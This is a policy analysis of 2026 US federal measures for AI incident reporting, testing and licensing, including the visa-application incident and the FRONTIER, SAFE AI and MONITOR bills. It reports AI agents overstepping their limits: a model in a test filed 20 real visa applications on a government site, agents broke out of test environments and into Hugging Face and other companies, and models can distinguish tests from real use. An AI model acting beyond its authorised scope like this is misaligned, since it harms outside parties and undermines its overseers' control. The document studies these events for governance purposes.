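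Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, did not sign. But Microsoft has agreed to government testing, so the voluntary arrangements cover different sets of companies.

### A demand to report incidents

Officials changed their tone on 9 October. In a statement, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the task force Trump had just set up under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, wrote that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, published the full text and noted that it did not make clear how officials would enforce the demand or punish a company that ignored it. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the statement a rare effort by the administration to exert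 more power over AI developers.

The statement reads like a legal duty, but it cites no statute, does not define an incident and sets no deadline more exact than "immediately". The officials mentioned the September accord, which they called a memorandum of understanding, but the companies that did not sign it had promised nothing. The Commerce Department could instead have used section 705 to send developers a mandatory questionnaire about incidents.

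On 15 October the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, took charge of building a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). According to Stan (2026), in *Trump’s AI task force starts work*, the meeting did not cover new laws or rules. As of early December, the system is not known to be in use.

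### Practices for handling incidents

The day after that meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) published the definitions that the task force's statement had lacked. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, described the document as the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing test environments.

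The agencies define a "control incident" as an event in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight their operator imposed. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, so this definition is much broader than California's, which mostly requires actual harm. The agencies' definition excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

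Most of the practices concern prevention and response. Companies should limit each agent to the access it needs, tell it where its task ends, and build ways to shut it down quickly. They should also assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in a test's security. The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information with the public. Hoefer notes that the document also provides for channels for companies to report incidents and near-misses to the three agencies, and calls for tamper-resistant logs and a root-cause analysis of each incident. Such logs would make later reports much easier to check.

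A company that wants to follow this guidance still has to decide for itself how serious an incident is, because the agencies left severity scores for future work. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also listed subjects that need more work, including how to share incident information and how to divide responsibilities between developers, deployers and users.

### Twenty visa applications

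The incident behind the October demand began during a test in which Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Hoefer recounts that when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real visa form on the State Department's public website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The model files one visa application |
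| August | It files 19 more |
| Late September | Anthropic discovers the applications |
| 8 October | Anthropic tells the State Department |
| 9 October | Anthropic gives the details to the task force and publishes a report. The task force issues its demand |
| 16 October | NIST, NSA and CISA publish their practices |

The State Department processed none of the applications, and an official said the model had not compromised or hacked any of the department's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists this kind of mistake with three others, including running commands on a server through a basic software flaw. The company judged that the cases had minimal real-world effects and were much less serious than the break-ins it had reported in July and September.

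Officials responded more harshly. The task force's leaders called the events "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems, told Anthropic to be fully open with the affected organisations and the public, and said it must help anyone the incidents had harmed. Anthropic had notified each agency but did not name them in its report, because the organisations had asked it not to and it wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The public therefore learned of the State Department's part from an official there.

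Most of the delay came before Anthropic discovered the applications, the first of which went unnoticed for around four months. The company then took about one to two and a half weeks to tell the State Department. The October guidance had recommended a strict list of the websites an agent may reach, and this control would probably have prevented the episode. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic has since revised how it evaluates models.

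### Would the 2024 rule have required a report?

The 2024 rule would have required Anthropic to report the visa applications only if BIS had asked about such events, because the quarterly notices did not cover incidents. The duty to report red-team results probably would not have required a report either, since filling in a practice form did not obviously test for any of the four dangers BIS had named.

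BIS could have asked about unauthorised actions under the rule's broad final subject, other safety or security information. If the rule had been in force and BIS had sent that question on 1 November, after the October notice, Anthropic's answer would have been due on 1 December, almost eight weeks after it actually contacted the State Department. The answer would also have gone only to BIS, which might not have passed it on.

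The voluntary report was therefore faster. But Anthropic chose to make it, and a company that said nothing about 20 incomplete forms would have broken no federal reporting rule. California's SB 53 probably did not require a report either, since nobody was hurt. BIS's advantage would have been its power to get an answer, by subpoena if necessary, once it knew what to ask.

### Speed, access and candour

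Voluntary arrangements can start quickly. The task force issued its demand on the day Anthropic briefed it, and the three agencies published their definitions a week later. BIS took more than ten months after E.O. 14110 to propose its rule and never finalized it. This comparison slightly overstates the speed of the voluntary approach, because an announcement takes less time than a working system. Eight weeks after the October demand, companies still had no public rules on what to report and how.

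The stronger argument for voluntary agreements is that they can give officials access to the model itself, which officials probably could not have demanded under section 705. A developer can provide this access before release, when test results are most useful, and officials do not have to prove that the request serves defence production.

One argument for voluntary reporting is that companies are more candid with officials they do not regard as opponents. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 gives this some support. The company's report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the July search that found three break-ins missed a fourth, from January, which Anthropic discovered only in August while collecting records for METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic published all of this, including the failure of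 its first search, which is much more than a company's lawyers would be likely to disclose in answer to a subpoena.

Yet a company that volunteers information also chooses what to leave out. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a House Democrat, asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, an outside company involved in the tests, had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, and whether anyone had been responsible for checking the network logs. Anthropic's first reply had not addressed this question. If BIS had received an incomplete answer, it could have sent the answer back with a 14-day deadline.

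A legal deadline would not have revealed the January break-in any sooner, because Anthropic did not know about it. To shorten that delay, a government would have to require companies to monitor their tests or admit auditors, and both requirements go beyond reporting.

### Refusals and threats

A voluntary scheme works least well for the companies it most needs to reach. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in E.O. 14409's coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Careful developers have the least to hide and are the most likely to volunteer. Volunteering also puts them at a disadvantage, because a company that publishes its incidents gets bad press while a silent rival may look safer. A legal duty would require both to report.

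The administration has responded to refusal with pressure. Emil Michael vowed to use export controls and other executive tools if AI companies did not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. After what happened to Fable 5, companies have reason to take that seriously, and the threat probably makes refusal rarer. But it also removes much of the appeal of a voluntary scheme, because Michael is building the channel companies are supposed to use to admit their failures and has also threatened to punish them for not cooperating. By contrast, pilots report their mistakes to NASA partly because NASA does not enforce the aviation rules.

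Pressure is also less predictable than law. BIS would have had to follow published rules on scope, deadlines and secrecy, and a company could have objected in court. A company facing an unwritten demand to cooperate does not know how much cooperation is enough. Fox Business's sources thought Anthropic should have engaged "on a deeper level", which is too vague for another company to follow.

Despite these problems, the voluntary arrangements have some value, because officials with access to a model can learn things they could not learn from any written report. A reporting duty could leave that access in place and add a minimum requirement for every large developer, whether or not it is on good terms with the White House.

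### Bills to restore a duty to report

Two proposals in Congress would create such a minimum without requiring companies to run new tests. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced one of them, the AI Incident Reporting Act, on 25 June 2026. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would have seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, which would have 48 hours to pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders and committee chairs.

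The answers to the 2024 survey may never have reached anyone who could act on them, and the 48-hour rule would fix this. A report that reaches Congress has a better chance of leading to change because Congress can pass a law if existing powers are too weak.

The visa case shows how much would depend on definitions. Even if Anthropic found the applications on the last day of September, a seven-day deadline would have fallen on 7 October, a day before it contacted the State Department. The company would have been late if the applications counted as a reportable incident and the seven days ran from their discovery. Whether they counted would be up to the Commerce Department, which would decide which models the law covered and set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and other experts. This flexibility would help the law keep up with the technology, but it would also let a reluctant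 administration set the thresholds so high that companies reported almost nothing.

Moran's bill would create a statutory duty, so a president could not end it by revoking an order. But as PYMNTS describes the bill, officials would hear of a dangerous capability after the company found it, and would not get the six months' notice of large training runs that BIS had proposed.

Gold reported that two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Brian Schatz, and two Republican senators, Katie Britt and James Lankford, presented the other proposal on 24 September. Their bill would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. The FTC is mainly a consumer protection agency with long experience of pursuing companies for misleading statements, so it is better placed to punish a false disclosure than to judge the quality of a test for biological weapons.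 Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force.

Neither bill is known to have become law by early December 2026. Congress is also considering the FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR bills, which go beyond reporting.

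## What do testing and licensing requirements add?

A testing requirement lets someone look for dangers the developer has missed or ignored. A licensing requirement also bars release until an authority approves it. The effect of either would depend on details such as when the test takes place and what officials must prove to block a model.

The developer of Heron, a hypothetical model, used 3 × 10^26 operations to train it and plans to release it in June. The company tested whether Heron could help someone make a biological weapon and found little danger, but it has not tested whether Heron can break into computers. Heron is very good at this, though nobody knows it yet. Several hundred employees could copy the model's weights from the server that stores them.

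### Heron under the 2024 reporting rule

BIS would have learned of the training run from a quarterly notice. The company would have answered BIS's questions by giving its biological results and describing how it guarded the weights. It would have had no hacking results to report, and an attentive official would have noticed that they were missing.

Nobody outside the company would have checked any of this. BIS could have asked more questions, but could not have ordered a hacking test, made the company restrict access to the weights or delayed the release. The test results might also have reached BIS only after June.

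### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would go further than reporting-only obligations. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models. None is known to have become law by 5 December 2026.

| | Who examines Heron | When | What the government can order |
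|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 reporting rule | Only the company | When the company chooses | Answers to questions |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | A private verifier with a federal licence | At least every six months | Extra assessments, and a temporary suspension if a catastrophe is imminent |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Before internal use and before release | Compliance with safety standards, and a block on release |
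| MONITOR Act | A private verifier | Before release | No release without approval |

### Private verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July as H.R. 9925, uses the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations. It then sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

- Every developer above the computing threshold must publish a report on each new model by the day of release and report serious incidents.
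- A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI. It must also follow a published safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and hire an auditor each year to check that it does.
- A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department.

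An auditor checks whether a company kept its promises, so a company that promised little about hacking could pass. The verifier instead judges whether the promises and precautions are good enough. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk.

Suppose Heron's developer is very large. The verifier can demand unredacted records and speak to staff, so it should find both the missing hacking test and the exposed weights. It sends its findings to the company and the government at the same time, so the company can't soften them first. The company then has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the verifier has another seven to say whether the plan is adequate.

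The timing is a weakness because a verifier that reported in February might not have to submit its next regular report until August, two months after Heron's release. The verifier must report within seven days if it decides that an earlier finding no longer holds, and the government can order an extra assessment at any time. But the July text doesn't require the release to wait for either.

The company could also reject the verifier's advice. It faces a fine of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond, but the bill sets no specific penalty for declining a recommended correction. Later regulations could make some corrections compulsory. A very large developer spends an average of at least $9 million a day on AI, so it would notice a fine of $1 million a day but could afford it.

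The Commerce Secretary could stop Heron only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. A missing test would not be enough for that finding, so the government would first have to order an assessment that included hacking. If the results showed such a risk, the Secretary could suspend Heron's development, internal use or release, or allow them only with specified security measures, such as tighter control of the weights.

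The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office sets out the limits on these orders. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final order lasts 90, renewable only if the Secretary makes a new finding. The company can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. The penalty for breaking an order is up to $10 million per violation per day.

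These powers would not apply to a model that had Heron's hacking skills but was trained with less computing power than the threshold. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold but not lower it.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version still relies on private verifiers, sets no binding federal safety standards, and is the least prescriptive of the three bills. Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who introduced the July version, has not formally joined the new one.

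### Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed in early December. The bill would combine safety frameworks and incident reports with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It is the only bipartisan bill of the three, since Maloy is a Republican.

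The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, including the company's employees. In Heron's case, officials would learn about its hacking ability before employees used the model on the company's computers. Evaluators on the premises would also be well placed to notice that hundreds of people could copy the weights, which no test of the model would reveal.

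Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The company would also be liable for unintended actions its models took against third parties. If Heron passed its tests but still broke into another firm's network, that firm would have a claim, giving the company a reason to go beyond the official tests.

Beyond rules for single models, the draft would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Several 2026 proposals would require reports on how much research AI does, but a reporting duty gives officials no such control.

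Most of these measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. If it were enacted on 1 January 2027, evaluators might not have to examine a model until July 2028. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but until testing was required, they would have to rely on whatever evidence companies, employees and voluntary testing provided.

### Licensing, from a 2023 outline to the MONITOR Act

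Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing in September 2023, seven weeks before Biden signed E.O. 14110. Their one-page framework called for an independent body to license companies that developed advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have had to manage risks, test models before release and report harmful incidents. The framework was not a bill, and it did not specify the exact threshold or the deadlines.

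The same two senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verifiers would do the testing. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had called for a law requiring independent monitors inside AI companies.

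Licensing would shift the burden of proof in Heron's case from officials to the company. The July FRONTIER text allows Heron to go on sale unless officials can show that a catastrophe is imminent. A licensing law would keep it off the market until the company satisfied the regulator, which could refuse the application solely because the hacking test was missing, even if officials did not know that Heron was dangerous.

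Requiring approval before release would do less to protect a model's weights from theft, because the weights exist as soon as training ends and a thief could copy them months before the company applied for approval. To prevent that, a law would have to set security rules for training and storage, or require a licence to train a model as well as to release it.

A fourth proposal may come from the Senate, where John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block certain unsafe models. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. As of mid-September, no text had been published, and the negotiators still disagreed over who should test the models.

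### The government already blocks models informally

Even without a licensing law, the executive branch has gained some control over model releases. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led the company to withdraw both models. The Congressional Research Service describes the government's action as a requirement to suspend access, and suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance.

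The Commerce Department used an "is-informed letter", according to Mills (2026) in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. With such a letter, the department tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports, without first writing a rule for everyone. Mills reports that the department acted after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards, and that it had never before applied export controls directly to model weights in this way.

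Two weeks later, OpenAI limited a release without any such letter. On 26 June, it gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but its description fits the OpenAI case well. The Anthropic case is more complicated because export law lets the government restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, though it doesn't give officials general power to approve models for Americans.

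The administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing models in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it. Heron's developer would therefore not know whether it needed a hacking test, and the release might depend on what the developer chose to tell officials and how they reacted.

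### Are the tests good enough?

An unreliable test does more harm when a release depends on it. Suppose companies submit 50 models in a year and two are dangerous. A test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones would flag about seven, five of them safe. Those five false alarms would lead to unnecessary conversations if officials only receive reports, but would keep safe models off the market if the test decides who gets a license.

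A false pass could also be worse than no test, because customers may trust a model that the government has approved. False passes are more likely with models that can distinguish a test from real use.

But the argument doesn't excuse every missing test. Heron's developer ran no hacking test at all, and even a crude one would probably have revealed an ability this strong. Hacking is also easier to measure than biological risk, because a tester can set up a computer and see whether the model breaks in. A sensible law could require such tests now and make approval depend only on those that have proved reliable.

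Testing can be dangerous. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation. A law that required more such evaluations without secure places to run them could cause the accidents it was meant to prevent.

The FRONTIER Act partly accounts for the immaturity of testing methods. Verifiers must explain how they will keep their tests up to date, and they lose their licences if their methods become obsolete. The bill's standard will be harder to apply because verifiers must weigh a model's benefits to millions of people against a small and uncertain chance of catastrophe, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

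### Are there enough testers?

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which CAISI must evaluate models before release but cannot block them. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend on the agency's staffing. Requiring developers to wait until the evaluation is finished would protect the public better, but an understaffed agency would then delay releases.

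The number of tests would be manageable at first. If five companies each released a major model every two months, evaluators would have 30 models a year to test. If each test took one team four weeks, three teams could test them all. The workload would grow quickly if every substantial update needed another evaluation, and skilled evaluators are as hard to hire for testing as for reading reports.

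Private verifiers could spread the work, but the companies they judge would hire them. The July FRONTIER text calls for rules on conflicts of interest and yearly federal reviews of the verifiers' independence. It also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe, which should attract more organisations to the work but weakens one incentive to do it well. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that with only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent.

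A shortage of testers could also delay the law's requirement to hire a verifier, which takes effect a year after the Commerce Department licenses the first one able to do the work. If no suitable organisation applies, the requirement never takes effect.

### How much delay would they cause?

While a developer waits for approval, it loses sales and the public loses any benefits the model would have brought. With a model like Heron, defenders also lose time they could have spent repairing their own systems, although early access for trusted partners, as in E.O. 14409, would reduce this loss.

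In the GPT-5.6 case, twelve days passed between the limited preview and the report that OpenAI could release the model widely. That is a short delay for a product that took months to build, but we can infer little from one case about how a formal system would perform with many applicants. A company also can't plan for a review with no published deadline, even if the last one ended quickly.

Audits don't have to delay a release, but companies object to them too. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry criticism of "aggressive auditing" and data-sharing duties in a June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. The Act's July text partly addresses this criticism by letting developers require auditors to read sensitive material on site and bar them from copying it.

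### Would the largest companies benefit?

Heavy regulation can protect established companies, because they can afford lawyers, evaluators and delays that would ruin a small rival. "Regulatory capture" means that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had used the term for a plan that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in November.

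Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the leading companies. Under the proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The charge that Amodei's plan would protect Anthropic is weak when applied to the waiting period, which would probably hurt the leading developers most. A company that had just built a much stronger model could not immediately use it to extend its lead, and its rivals would have two or three months to catch up. The charge is more plausible when applied to a costly licence that every newcomer needed. Whether the plan would protect Anthropic therefore depends on the thresholds and fees that legislators would have to set.

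An earlier Anthropic proposal gives critics better evidence. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill the company had circulated in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of harm on the scale SB 53 defines as catastrophic. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and the law would override some state AI laws. Anthropic called these sensible policies it had advocated since June.

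Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. A company can benefit from a weak law that prevents a stronger one. But the July FRONTIER text has similar limits on emergency orders, so the draft's high threshold for them does not by itself prove that Anthropic was protecting itself. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that after safety advocates objected, the company said it would revise the draft.

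OpenAI also supports parts of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that the company had never before backed a federal requirement for outside audits. Its support could reflect self-interest, sincere concern, or both, so it can't settle the question. Who bears the costs is better evidence. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, points out that the bill bases its coverage on large investments in research and development, which spares start-ups. Under the July text, a company that had spent $500 million on AI would have to report on its models but not hire an auditor or a verifier.

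### Could officials misuse the power to approve?

A president who controls releases could reward friendly companies and punish critics. The Center for American Progress describes two hypothetical cases. In one, an administration secretly gives one political party early access to a powerful model. In the other, it holds back a product to help a rival company in which the president's family has invested. The present system has no published rules that would expose either.

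The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when it imposed the export controls. That doesn't show the controls were retaliation, and the think tank accepts that they may have been legitimate. Without published criteria or a public explanation of the evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether they were.

Emergency orders are easier to supervise than licences. Under the July FRONTIER text, the Secretary must give written reasons for an order, the order expires and Congress receives a copy. A licensing authority can hold back a model just by leaving an application unanswered. A licensing law would need deadlines, published criteria and a right to challenge both delays and refusals in court.

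Strict limits on blocking models protect companies from political abuse but also make it harder to stop a dangerous model. Under the July bill, federal officials could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophe only through the bill's emergency orders. They could no longer use an export letter, which requires less proof, for that purpose. This would slow officials down, though one with good evidence could still obtain a provisional order, and could do so without notice if the danger left no time for it.

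### Is reporting a step towards testing?

The July FRONTIER text suggests that legislators can build on requirements that companies have already begun to follow. Much of the bill follows California's SB 53, including its requirements for safety frameworks, model reports and summaries of risks from internal use. The bill adds audits, verifiers and emergency orders. It also makes the theft of weights reportable even if nobody is hurt, which closes one of the gaps in the California law.

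Disclosures also helped create demand for stronger laws. When Jacobs presented the SAFE AI outline, she cited models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. Much of that evidence came from mostly voluntary reports by the developers.

A reporting requirement can also take the place of a testing requirement. California's legislators dropped the audits planned for 2030 but kept the disclosure rules, and companies that had opposed SB 1047 found the weaker law acceptable. Once a reporting law exists, a legislator who wants tests has to explain why reporting is not enough, and may have to wait years for evidence of that.

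The danger is greatest when a federal reporting law also stops states from going further. The July FRONTIER text would have barred states from imposing new requirements for catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. If Congress had kept that clause but removed the verifiers and emergency orders, no state could have filled the gap. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws.

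On this evidence, reporting is more likely to lead to testing if the law leaves room for stricter rules and requires a review of the results by a fixed date. But no federal testing requirement for these models has passed, so SB 53 shows only that reporting can lead to stronger bills.

### What testers and licensors still need from reports

An evaluator has to know that a model exists before testing it. Under the July FRONTIER text, large developers would have to file a statement before developing or operating a frontier model, but it would cover only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. They would not have to report planned training runs or computing clusters in it. Officials would learn less in this respect than under the 2024 rule, so a testing agency would have less time to prepare for Heron.

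The evaluator also needs to know what has changed since the last test. If Heron's developer improves the model's coding after the evaluation, the hacking result may no longer apply. Someone must also report who holds copies of the weights, because the evaluator can't learn about the other copies by testing one.

Regulators still need reports after they approve a model. A regulator might license Heron in June because of a safeguard that users learn to defeat in August. Unless the company or someone else reports this, the regulator will not know it has reason to reconsider the licence.
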